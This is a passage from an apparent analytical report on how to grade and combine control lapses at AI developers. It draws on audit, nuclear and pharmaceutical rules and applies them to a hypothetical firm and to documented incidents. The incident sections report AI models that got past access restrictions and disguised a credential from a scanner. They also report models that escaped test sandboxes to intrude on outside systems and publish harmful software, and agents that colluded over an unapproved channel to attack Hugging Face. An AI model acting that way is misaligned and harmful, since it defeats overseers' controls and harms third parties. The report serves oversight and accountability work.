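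Uncertainty enters when Tarnbrook's board asks about next year. The auditors can then treat the 20 releases as a sample of how the control behaves, and look for the highest constant failure rate *p* that is still compatible with the result. The usual convention, somewhat stricter than the wholesaler's 90 percent, is to accept any rate that would produce so few lapses at least 5 percent of the time. If there were no lapses, the limit is the solution of

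(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 14 percent.

With two lapses, the auditors have to add up the chances of zero, one and two:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ + 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹ + 190*p*²(1 − *p*)¹⁸ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 28 percent.

| Lapses in 20 releases | Rate last year | Highest compatible rate (95% one-sided limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 5% | 22% |
| 2 | 10% | 28% |
| 6 | 30% | 51% |

A year without a lapse is therefore weak evidence that a control is sound. Tarnbrook would need 59 clean releases in a row, about three years' worth, to lower the limit to 5 percent, and 299 to lower it to 1 percent. A small change, such as a rise from no lapses to two, may also be chance, because a control with a constant 5 percent failure rate will show two or more lapses in about a quarter of all years.

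The limit also shouldn't be read as a forecast, because it assumes that next year's releases will resemble last year's. That assumption fails if a developer doubles its pace or loses half its evaluation team. The PCAOB requires auditors to give a similar warning in their reports, that projecting a control's effectiveness into the future is risky because conditions may change and compliance may deteriorate. Tarnbrook's auditors should give the board both figures, labeling the first as what happened and the second as what the evidence can't exclude.

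### How nuclear regulators stopped adding up minor findings

Other industries have written rules for how minor faults combine, and those rules differ. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) uses a table called the Action Matrix to assign a plant one of five levels of oversight, based on its performance statistics and its inspection findings, which are color-coded from Green to Red.

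| Column | What puts a plant there | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the company identified itself | Normal inspections |
| 2 | Any other White results | Extra inspection of the company's analysis of the causes |
| 3 | One Yellow result | Broader inspection, including whether the safety culture contributed |
| 4 | Several Yellow results or one Red | Very broad inspection and an outside review of the safety culture |
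| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | Order to shut down |

Several Yellow results together still move a plant to a worse column, but White results no longer do. Until recently, three or more White results in the same area of performance put a plant in Column 3, just as one Yellow did. The NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) proposed ending this rule, arguing that White results have only low to moderate significance and that no plant had reached Column 3 by accumulating them since 2015. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that the commissioners approved the change in January 2026. An older version of the NRC's manual had also counted two White results that lasted five quarters or more as grounds for Column 4.

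The absence of such cases may mean that the old rule was unnecessary, or that it encouraged companies to fix problems before a third White result. The NRC's color bands also suggest a reason for combining findings. Three White findings near the top of their band would together add almost 3 in 100,000 to the yearly frequency of core damage, enough for a Yellow rating if it came from a single finding. Three near the bottom would add only about 3 in a million. Counting to three was therefore a crude substitute for adding up the risks, and the new rule drops the count without replacing it with a sum of the risks.

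This is less risky for the NRC than it would be for an AI developer, because the NRC has detailed models of how much a White finding matters at a particular plant. It also looks for patterns in other ways. If several White results concern the same area, the company must analyze their causes together. Inspectors label findings, including Green ones, by broad causes that the NRC calls cross-cutting areas. A "theme" exists if, within 12 months, at least 20 findings relate to human performance or at least 12 relate to how the company finds and fixes problems. A single finding can also be enough for a theme if it shows that more than one employee is afraid to raise safety concerns. A theme that persists through three consecutive assessments normally becomes a formal "cross-cutting issue".

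Counts like these depend on how much inspection is done. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), recent and proposed reforms reduce routine inspection hours by 38 percent. If findings fell in proportion, a plant that used to have 20 findings in human performance would have about 12 and would no longer reach the threshold, even though nothing at the plant had improved. The commissioners have told the staff to reconsider the thresholds. Under any rule that counts lapses, a developer that cut its internal audit budget would show the same false improvement.

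### Medicines factories and management certificates

Inspectors of medicines factories grade departures from good manufacturing practice (GMP) as critical, major or other, and they combine minor ones. *Guidance on Classification of GMP Deficiencies* (2019), from PIC/S, an international network of medicines regulators, allows several related "other" deficiencies to be graded together as major, and several related deficiencies below the critical level to be graded together as critical.

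The guidance doesn't set a number of deficiencies that leads to a higher grade. An inspector can raise the grade by one level if the combination meets the definition of the higher grade, and has to explain the reason in the report. A critical deficiency requires a significant risk of a product that harms patients, or fraud or falsified data. Ten untidy labels therefore aren't critical just because of their number, but a single falsified record can be. Under that rule, the false "complete" entry for release 17 would get the highest grade regardless of the model's capabilities.

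The guidance also lets inspectors raise the grade of a fault that the company has not corrected since a previous inspection, particularly if it made little effort to do so. Inspectors usually don't grade one-off minor discrepancies and mention them as informal comments instead.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the firms that certify companies' management systems, including the information security systems for which AI developers hold certificates. Its 2015 edition distinguishes minor from major nonconformities. Several minor ones that concern the same requirement or issue may demonstrate a systemic failure and so count as a major one. Here too the faults must be related, and the auditor decides how many are enough.

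A fixed count is predictable and hard to dispute, but it treats trivial and near-serious lapses alike. A definition without a count avoids this problem but leads to more disagreement between auditors. A release review can use both. A certain number of related lapses, perhaps three, should require the auditor to examine them as a group and grade them by their combined risk.

### When lapses become normal

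None of these rules helps if staff stop recording something as a lapse. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this can happen in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped past the rubber O-ring seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The design did not allow for any damage to these seals, but engineers had found some after the shuttle program's second flight, in 1981, and after several later ones. They analyzed the damage, concluded that it was within a safe margin, and continued flying. The damage they had already accepted became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, most of the people involved followed NASA's procedures and did not think they were gambling.

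Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, criticized the reasoning behind the safe margin. Officials had said a seal that eroded a third of the way through had a safety factor of three, although it was not supposed to erode at all. He also objected to treating earlier successes as proof of safety. Challenger was lost on the shuttle program's twenty-fifth mission. By the same calculation as for Tarnbrook's releases, the 24 earlier flights without a loss were compatible with a loss rate of up to 12 percent.

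Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex systems, argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan's explanation put too much weight on culture and too little on power. The events of the night before the launch support him. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did not see the risk as normal and advised against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. Vaughan's argument also relies on hindsight. Organizations accept small anomalies all the time, usually without a disaster, so an auditor can't judge from one disaster how dangerous the habit generally is.

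An auditor can look for evidence of both explanations without settling the dispute. Waivers and relaxed rules are signs of gradual acceptance, while exceptions approved by the same few managers are signs of the use of power. The log of lapses should therefore include rule changes and the name of whoever allowed each exception. Suppose Tarnbrook decides that executives may sign the form up to three days after a release. All six late signatures would then comply with the rules, and next year's compliance rate would rise without any change in behavior. The auditor should keep counting by the old rule until someone outside the product team has shown that the new one is safe.

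### A procedure for combining lapses

No standard prescribes a complete method for release reviews, but one can be assembled from these parts:

1. Record every lapse, waiver and relaxed rule, with the release, hazard, control objective, cause and the person who allowed it.
2. Trace the lapses to deficiencies and grade each deficiency alone.
3. Group the deficiencies and their lapses by hazard, control objective, release and underlying cause.
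4. Estimate the chance that each group lets a dangerous release through. Add the risks of lapses in different releases, multiply the miss rates of successive layers, and allow for shared causes.
5. Compare the result with the line for the highest rung involved. A group never gets a lower grade than its worst member.
6. Ask COSO's question about each component: do the lapses show that a whole part of the system is missing or not working?

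The six late signatures at Tarnbrook form an obvious group, but combining them does not raise their grade, because none of them added any risk. However, Tarnbrook's software let six models go out without a signed form, so it would presumably also let one out if no executive had made a decision at all. This is a separate design deficiency. Combined with the override, it means that a product team could have released a model that nobody had fully evaluated or approved. Repairing the override alone would leave the design deficiency in place.

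Grouping by cause requires some investigation. Suppose that eight of the 20 releases went out in the last two weeks of a quarter, and that each of the eight lapses occurred in a different release, seven of them in those weeks. If lapses fell on releases at random, the chance of at least seven falling in those weeks would be 97 in 125,970, or less than 0.1 percent. An auditor who tries enough groupings will eventually find a coincidence, but a pattern this strong would be unlikely to arise by chance even in twenty tries. It points to deadlines as a shared cause, which would remain after Tarnbrook had repaired each control.

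| Group at Tarnbrook | Graded separately | Graded together |
|---|---|---|
| Six late signatures | Lowest | Lowest |
| Override, and software that does not require a signature | Top for the override | Top, until Tarnbrook repairs both |
| Seven lapses near the end of a quarter | Lowest to top | Top, with deadlines as the cause to repair |
| The following year's three bad habits, for rung 3 models | Middle or lowest | Top |

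Combining lapses changes the grade only in the last row. An auditor could have approved each habit with a mild comment, and the board would not have learned that the chance of a dangerous release was almost 12 percent.

### When a lapse leaves the count

A lapse can't count forever, or every developer that operates long enough would eventually receive the most severe grade. Removing each lapse after twelve months would be the simplest rule, but a leading developer may make only about three major releases in that time, and three releases without a lapse are weak evidence that its controls work.

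The NRC counts a White, Yellow or Red finding until the company passes a follow-up inspection of the causes and repairs, rather than for a fixed period. Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, can raise the grade of a deficiency that a factory has not corrected by the follow-up inspection. Both rules give the company a reason to repair the fault instead of waiting for the finding to expire.

The evidence needed for a release review should depend on the kind of deficiency. The auditors can test a repaired design directly, for example by registering a dummy model, leaving its evaluation unfinished and trying to release it. If the software blocks the release by every route they know of, the auditors can stop counting the old override, because unchanged software should behave the same way next time. They need a longer record to judge whether a human habit has changed. Twenty clean releases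 would exclude failure rates above 14 percent, a modest standard that Tarnbrook could meet in a year. A developer with one major release every 110 days, the pace Gomez and colleagues found, would need six years, so it would have to include its minor releases or test its staff with unannounced exercises.

Whether lapses are combined also depends on how they are dated. In one of the NRC's examples, a plant closes one Yellow finding in the middle of a quarter, and inspectors identify another later that quarter. The NRC does not settle the second finding's color until the following quarter, but it still counts the two as overlapping because it dates a finding from the start of the quarter in which inspectors presented it to the company. Without such a rule, a developer could avoid a combined grade by disputing one finding until it had closed the other.

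After a deficiency is no longer counted, its record should stay on file. If the same fault returns, the auditor will know that the first repair failed and can treat the old and new lapses as one group.

### How to stop a developer from splitting one failure into many

The PIC/S guidance acknowledges that how inspectors write up and group deficiencies can affect the grade. A developer that drafts its own reports could exploit this. Suppose one fault adds 5 percent a year to the chance of a dangerous rung 3 release, well over the 1 percent line. If the developer reports it as ten faults in ten teams, each adding 0.5 percent, none is over the line. The line was meant to limit the risk from one deficiency, so splitting the fault lets the developer apply the 1 percent limit ten times.

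Rules that count findings create the opposite incentive, to merge a dozen lapses into a single entry called "documentation issues". Adding up the risk removes most of the advantage of splitting or merging lapses, because ten risks of 0.5 percent total about 5 percent however the report groups them. The threshold should therefore apply to the group as well as to each deficiency.

The auditor, not the developer, should also decide where one deficiency ends and another begins. In practice, lapses can be treated as one deficiency if a single repair would fix them all. For example, if one software change would have prevented lapses in ten teams, those lapses are one deficiency. Within a group of lapses, each should count only once, even if it appears in several records. The NRC has a similar rule for a single fault that produces both an inspection finding and a bad performance statistic.

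The NRC now leaves White findings out of the Action Matrix if the company identified them, to encourage companies to look for problems. In their 2025 proposal, the NRC staff noted that people could misread this as a claim that such findings matter less. A release review could instead count lapses that the developer reports itself toward the combined risk, because a weak layer misses just as many dangerous models no matter who finds the weakness. The review could reward honest reporting in other ways.

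Developers can split releases as well as failures. A team that wants to avoid a full evaluation could divide one large update into seven small ones, each within the usual 6 points. Comparing every version with the last fully evaluated one prevents this.

Rounding can also hide risks. If an auditor works in powers of ten and records every chance below 1 percent as negligible, ten risks of 0.5 percent will disappear from the total. She should add the risks before rounding.

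## Grading documented lapses at AI developers

Anyone grading a real developer from outside has to rely on the company's own reports, a few independent investigations and press accounts, whereas Tarnbrook's auditors could open every file. No company or regulator appears to have graded the following cases on a scale like this one, so the grades here are judgments based on an incomplete public record.

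The cases are either failures of release review, in which a model reaches users without the checks it should have had, or failures of containment, in which a model still in testing reaches computers outside the test. A perfect release review would not prevent a containment failure, because nobody has decided to release the model. Containment therefore needs its own control objective, which is that no model under test can reach a system outside its test environment. The ladder of magnitudes still applies, because it describes what a model could do without safeguards, and testers often switch safeguards off to measure that. For containment, likelihood is the chance that a model gets out and nobody stops it in time.

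### GPT-4 in Bing without the safety board's approval

In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on Bing search users in India, months before the model's public release. The two companies had set up a joint safety board to review systems before release, but Microsoft went ahead without the board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, adds that OpenAI had advised against the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, also describes the test as unapproved.

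The facts are less certain here than in the other cases. In a statement in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*, Microsoft said it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". According to Madhyamam, the company first denied that the tests involved GPT-4 and confirmed it only after The New Yorker's article. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dates public testing to November 2022 and reports that the chatbot was already misbehaving.

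If the accounts are right, Microsoft skipped a required approval, which is a deficiency in operation. It could do so because apparently nothing in the arrangement stopped one partner from launching alone, which is a deficiency in design.

GPT-4 was more than a small update, so its predecessor's test results would have ruled out little. Unless OpenAI already had its own results for GPT-4, the auditor has to assume the most dangerous ability that nobody had ruled out, which puts the model on rung 3. The public accounts mention no other safeguard that would have caught a dangerous launch. If 5 percent of releases are dangerous, as in the Tarnbrook example, skipping the whole review leaves a risk five times the invented threshold for rung 3. The lapse therefore provisionally gets the most severe grade.

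Test results from before the launch could lower the grade to the lowest on the scale if they showed that GPT-4 was far below any dangerous level. Some graders would go that low without test results, arguing that no chatbot of 2022 could have helped much with a weapon. They are probably right about the chatbots, and the danger levels used here come from documents written years later. But the same gap in controls would have let Microsoft launch a stronger model the same way.

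OpenAI's directors were poorly placed to notice the lapse. According to Madhyamam, the director Tasha McCauley heard about the test informally after a board meeting. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman, the chief executive, told the board that the joint committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that another director, Helen Toner, later learned it had approved only one. If so, the directors were relying on what executives told them instead of the committee's records, and an auditor would grade that deficiency separately.

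### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges possible harm to users' mental health and a risk of emotional over-reliance.

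The deficiency in this case is one of design, because staff appear to have followed the review process. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could check their concern. Its evaluations of problems such as deception and hallucination were used mostly to track progress and did not block launches. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

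The trial with users falls well short of the precision required of a compensating control. It measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like sycophantic answers, so a more sycophantic model could have scored higher. The evaluators also had trouble seeing the problem in advance because it may have arisen only from the combination of several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself.

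Monitoring and rollback deserve some credit. OpenAI noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. That is fast enough to limit emotional dependence that grows slowly, but not to protect a user who acts on bad advice the same evening.

OpenAI itself concluded that it should not have launched the update, so there is little doubt that this was a dangerous release in the scale's sense. Its magnitude is harder to settle. A single conversation could contribute to a death, but hardly to 50, which suggests rung 2 and a middle grade. However, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 100 million of them used the updated model and one in a million was seriously harmed by it, that would be 100 people. This is twice the number in the Illinois Act,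 although the Act counts only harm from a single incident.

Two careful graders could disagree about whether to add up harm across users. Adding it up makes sense from the victims' point of view, but it would put almost any fault in a very popular product on rung 3, including faults a developer can correct within days. The middle grade seems right on the known facts, but evidence that the update had contributed to many serious injuries would raise it to the top grade.

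### Anthropic's departures from its policy in 2024

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reviews the company's first year under the policy, its safety framework, and reports a small number of departures from it, with three examples. Staff completed one set of evaluations three days late. The policy was unclear about how and where to record changes to the provisional evaluations it listed. And in some evaluations, the testers might have gotten slightly better performance from the model with standard techniques, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

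All three are weaknesses in the part of the release review that measures capabilities. The late evaluations are an operating failure, and the unclear record is a design flaw. The weaker testing could be either, depending on whether the written procedure required the standard techniques.

Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. It had used the three extra days to improve the evaluations, it considered the substituted tests more accurate than the provisional ones, and its models were still well short of the thresholds. This supports the lowest grade for each of the three lapses, and for all three combined.

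The weaker testing deserves the closest look, though, because it can only make a model appear safer than it is. As with Tarnbrook's skipped evaluations, whether that matters depends on how far the model was from the threshold. Anthropic described its margin only as sufficient in its announcement, so an auditor would ask for the scores and move the finding to the middle or top grade if they were close to the threshold.

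She would also record the two lessons Anthropic drew, that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company should track compliance better. A more flexible rule may well be better, but it also turns some future lapses into permitted behavior, just as a three-day allowance would for Tarnbrook's signatures. The policy has since changed much further. The current version is *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), so these old departures are weak evidence of how well Anthropic follows its present rules.

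### An internal model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that can work on a problem by itself for very long periods. After evaluating the model, OpenAI let some employees use it under monitoring, and it did things that the evaluations had not revealed. In one case, it was told to share its results only on an internal channel, but it got around the restrictions on outside access and posted them on a public website. In another, it disguised a login credential so that an automatic scanner would not block it.

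OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had observed, trained the model to keep to its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. It then restored limited access. When it published the account several weeks later, it had seen no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

This is a failure of release review, if moving a model from research to employees counts as a release. OpenAI evaluated the model before that step, so it treated the step as one. The failure is a design deficiency because OpenAI had built its tests for models that give up sooner. Earlier models had also tried to post their results publicly but gave up when the restrictions stopped them, while the new model found a way past the restrictions in about an hour.

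Staged access was the compensating control, and it largely worked. Few people had the model, someone was monitoring it, and OpenAI could switch it off. But the controls were weaker than they look in hindsight. Checks on individual actions had missed dangerous sequences of actions, and by the time OpenAI removed the public post, other participants in the same programming contest had seen the method. They went on to use it in their own entries. The information was harmless, but OpenAI could not have taken it back if it had been dangerous.

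A model that can escape a restricted environment in an hour might well belong on rung 3. If the monitoring is given full credit, the missing tests would get the middle grade, which seems fairest. A strict grader would give the monitoring no credit, arguing that nobody had shown beforehand how often it caught such behavior, and would choose the top grade. Records of such a test would settle the matter in favor of the middle grade. If the whole company had been using the model, the top grade would be hard to avoid.

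### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a containment failure in its cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company and Irregular, an outside firm that provided the test environments, had misunderstood each other about internet access. The models were told they had no internet access, but the connection was open. In six test runs, Anthropic's models reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to three organizations. The worst intrusion exposed passwords and a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

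The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to search its own records. The fault affected about one in 23,500 of the 141,006 runs Anthropic checked, which would make it trivial if graded by frequency.

Leaving the connection open was a deficiency in operation. The deficiency in design is more serious, because the procedure did not require anyone to confirm that the environment was sealed, and no live monitor was in place to stop a model that got out. In a follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

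Several things limited the damage but don't count as compensating controls. The public software registry removed the harmful package after about an hour, but by then it had run on all 15 systems. One of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but another reached the same conclusion and continued, so an auditor can't rely on a model to stop. Anthropic also warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The safeguards in Anthropic's public products would have blocked the intrusions, but the testers had switched them off.

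The magnitude depends on what the models could have done. Rung 3 is the better starting point, because Anthropic runs these tests to find out what a new model can do, and nobody could have ruled out serious harm before they began. A lenient grader could choose rung 2 and the middle grade, since the models used only basic techniques against weakly protected systems. At rung 3, with no safeguard that could have stopped a capable model in time, the incidents receive the top grade. The grade would fall to the middle one if Anthropic could show that a second, tested barrier had been working throughout, such as an independent block on outside connections for the more dangerous runs.

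Anthropic found and published the intrusions itself, and the two victims it managed to reach had not noticed them. Reporting a lapse does not lower its grade.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented case is also a failure of containment. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models as agents, which use software tools on their own. Agents in one cybersecurity test escaped their environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had never approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

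OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and its shorter companion, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), show how many chances the company had to stop it:

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message channel and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July security incident did not grasp its significance |
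| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the test and the message channel | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to a shared software service | OpenAI shut the service down, rebuilt it, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None until 19 July, when another alert led OpenAI to stop the test |

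OpenAI can argue that it had tested the environment and that the agents got out by finding flaws nobody knew about. Under the NRC's approach, an inspector grades only conditions that the company's poor performance caused, and an unknown flaw in another firm's software might not qualify. But this defense covers at most part of the case. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login for the shared service, a deficiency in the design of the isolation that let them set up their first message channel without exploiting any software flaw.

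A second deficiency is that OpenAI did not use its monitoring software on these tests. The software checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI already used it on much of its training and internal programming work, but use elsewhere in the company earns no credit. The company later estimated that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. The tests also lacked the standing instructions and other protections of OpenAI's public products. In later experiments, these protections reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold.

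Another, simpler precaution would have been to set aside unsolved tasks until someone had confirmed that each had a solution. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message channel during the attack, so setting them aside might have removed much of the agents' reason to look elsewhere.

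The third deficiency, in the handling of warnings, is probably the most important. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion, and responders correctly traced it to the test. If a clear rule required them to stop the run, continuing was a failure of operation. If no such rule existed, the fault was in the design, which seems more likely because OpenAI has since begun writing clearer rules on who must respond and who can halt a test. OpenAI concedes a deficiency in the shorter of its two documents, where it writes that the early signs "should have" led to an earlier response, but not in the technical report, where it writes only that they "could have".

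Commentators also differ in emphasis. The security research firm IANS presents the case as a failure of incident response in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the missed signals. The emphasis affects which fix is needed, because better isolation would not keep staff from letting a test continue after an alarm. The case gets the top grade either way, because the agents attacked well-protected systems without human direction, which puts them on rung 3 at least and arguably on rung 4, and nothing stopped them in time.

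If responders had stopped the test on 27 June and kept it closed until they understood what had happened, their monitoring would have counted as a compensating control that worked. The flawed isolation might then have received the middle grade.

The independent investigation can't confirm the most important part of this assessment. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and read many transcripts, but OpenAI limited the scope to events between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope, and Wijk and colleagues did not see its report before publication. Most public information about who saw the warnings and what they decided therefore comes from OpenAI.

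### A release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had planned a public release for October and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope during internal tests. The release review appears to have worked, since staff tested the final product and the company shelved the launch after a bad result.

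There is no known deficiency to grade, but an auditor should not conclude that the review is effective, because one blocked launch shows only that the control can work. She would want to know whether the test that exposed the problem was required or just something an employee happened to try, and whether an executive could have launched anyway. OpenAI also made the decision two months after the Hugging Face attack, when outsiders were watching the company closely, and the review may be less strict when there is less scrutiny.

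The comparison with GPT-4o is still encouraging. In 2025, OpenAI launched with favorable numbers despite testers' doubts. It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when they are hard to quantify. If records showed that the GPT-6.1 decision followed from that rule, they would be good evidence that OpenAI had fixed the earlier deficiency.

### Anthropic's lapses taken together

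Anthropic's follow-up report also describes several lesser lapses from 2026, which are a useful test of the rules for combination. Some concern reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. If a task has a loophole, the model can learn to cheat. By spring, Anthropic was producing these tasks faster than it could vet them, and froze changes for about a month to catch up. It flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use for various problems.

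| Lapse | What it weakens | Grade alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings about flawed training tasks | The model's willingness to stay within limits | Lowest or middle |
| A fraction of training runs accidentally rewarded or penalized the model's written reasoning | The model's behavior, and monitors that read its reasoning | Lowest or middle |
| Various internal test environments had faulty settings, though no outside system came to harm | Isolation | Lowest or middle |
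| Staff reviewed many evaluations only by sampling them afterwards | Monitoring | Middle |

These lapses belong in one group because they share a hazard: a model attacking outside systems during a test. Training, isolation and monitoring each guard against it in turn. Suppose each layer normally fails 10 percent of the time, as Tarnbrook's did. If one layer's failure rate triples, all three layers fail together for 0.3 percent of models. If all three rates triple, they fail together for 2.7 percent. For a developer that tests one such model a year, only the 2.7 percent figure is above the 1 percent line for rung 3. Most developers test more than one, so their yearly risk is higher.

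Training and monitoring are not fully independent safeguards. Anthropic tries to avoid training on a model's written reasoning because the model might learn to hide what it is really doing. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then miss more, so accidentally training on the reasoning could weaken both safeguards.

The link between training and attacks has some experimental support. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems, while the company's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed tasks can produce such behavior, but it does not show that they did so in the three real incidents, where a far smaller share of the training was flawed. Anthropic calls the connection a hypothesis. A separate incident also points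 to training. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that one of Anthropic's models had taken unauthorized actions online during a test that intentionally gave it internet access. No barrier had failed, so the model's behavior was at fault.

Together, the lesser lapses deserve the most severe grade, even without counting the open connection. An auditor who had known about them in the spring could have warned the board before anyone discovered the intrusions. If a grader doubts that the training flaws mattered and removes that layer from the calculation, tripling the other two gives 0.9 percent, just under the threshold. The group excludes the 2024 departures because a late evaluation two years earlier has nothing to do with how a model behaves in a test today.

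### The grades side by side

| Case | Kind of failure | Design or operation | Grade | Where two reasonable graders could differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing, 2022 | Release review | Both | Top, provisionally | Lowest, if the grader accepts without test results that a chatbot of 2022 could not be dangerous |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Release review | Design | Middle | Top, if the grader adds up harm across all users |
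| Anthropic's departures, reported in 2024 | Release review | Both | Lowest | Middle for the weaker testing, if the grader doubts the margin without seeing scores |
| OpenAI's paused internal model, 2026 | Release review | Design | Middle | Top, if the grader gives no credit for monitoring that nobody had tested |
| Anthropic's open connection, 2026 | Containment | Both | Top | Middle, if the grader relies on the basic techniques the models used |
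| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Containment | Design, possibly both | Top | Little dispute about the grade, but much about whether isolation or the response to warnings was the main fault |
| Anthropic's lesser lapses combined, 2026 | Containment | Both | Top | Middle, if the grader doubts that flawed training contributed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | None known | Neither | None | Whether one blocked launch is evidence of a sound review |

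## Who assigns the grade and how reliable grades are

Even outsiders with nothing at stake would disagree on several of those grades. In practice, the grader may have caused the failure, may report to the person who did, or may hope to keep the company as a client. Accounting researchers have two decades of financial grades in which to look for such effects, and they have found that auditors often report a material weakness only after an error in the accounts has come to light, although the standard requires them to grade a deficiency by the errors it could allow.

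### Top grades that follow the error

Researchers usually test the grades by taking companies that later restated (corrected) their accounts and checking whether the control reports issued with the wrong figures disclosed a material weakness. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, did this for companies whose controls were known to have been weak at the time. Only 32.4 percent had disclosed a weakness in those reports, and the share fell over the years. The other companies and their auditors had reported that the controls were effective.

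The same researchers and Biyu Wu later studied 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 (20 percent) had reported a material weakness before announcing the restatement, according to Global Compliance News' *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015).

More recent figures are similar. The Center for Audit Quality's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States* covers 5,793 restatements from 2013 to 2022. The center, which represents audit firms, concludes that managers' disclosures of material weaknesses do not predict restatements. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, Cunningham's (2025) testimony to a US House subcommittee, cites the center's figures for material restatements. Between 8 and 26 percent of control reports issued before the restatement identified the relevant problem, compared with 50 to 60 percent of those issued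 afterwards.

Even a known error does not reliably lead to the most severe grade. *Current Issues, Trends, and Open Questions In Audits of Internal Control*, a speech by then PCAOB board member Jeanette Franzel, gives figures for 2014. Of 3,874 companies whose auditors gave an opinion on their controls, 438 had restated earlier accounts. More than 76 percent of the restating companies received a clean opinion on their controls in the year they announced the restatement. Some may have repaired the control before year-end, and some restatements correct errors that were too small to matter in the original accounts. Franzel still thought the figures pointed to undisclosed weaknesses.

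In his dissertation, *Material Weakness Discovery Lag and Misstatement Risk*, Calvin (2017) measured how long after a misstatement auditors report a weakness in the same area. He used 8,648 company-years of data from 2004 to 2013 and, for the companies that restated, compared the misstated accounts with the accounts in which auditors reported weaknesses. In the year of the misstatement, auditors had reported a weakness in the same area in only 3.5 to 4 percent of cases. They reported a new one in that area a year later in 15 to 23 percent of cases, two years later in 9 percent and three years later in 6.5 percent. In about two thirds of cases, auditors took more than three years to find the weakness or never found it.

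### Why the grades are late

An auditor can miss a weakness, or find it and grade it too low, and the evidence points mostly to missing it. Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka, in *Exploring the Auditor's Role in Internal Control Misreporting*, had access to confidential PCAOB data on companies' deficiencies, including the lesser ones, and on inspectors' criticisms of the audits. They found that auditors often failed to identify the control that mattered, and they suspect that weak incentives and a lack of expertise contributed. Choudhary also found that lesser deficiencies did not predict restatements, according to the Jim Hamilton blog (2017). If auditors had been finding dangerous weaknesses and grading them too low, one would expect the lesser deficiencies to predict restatements.

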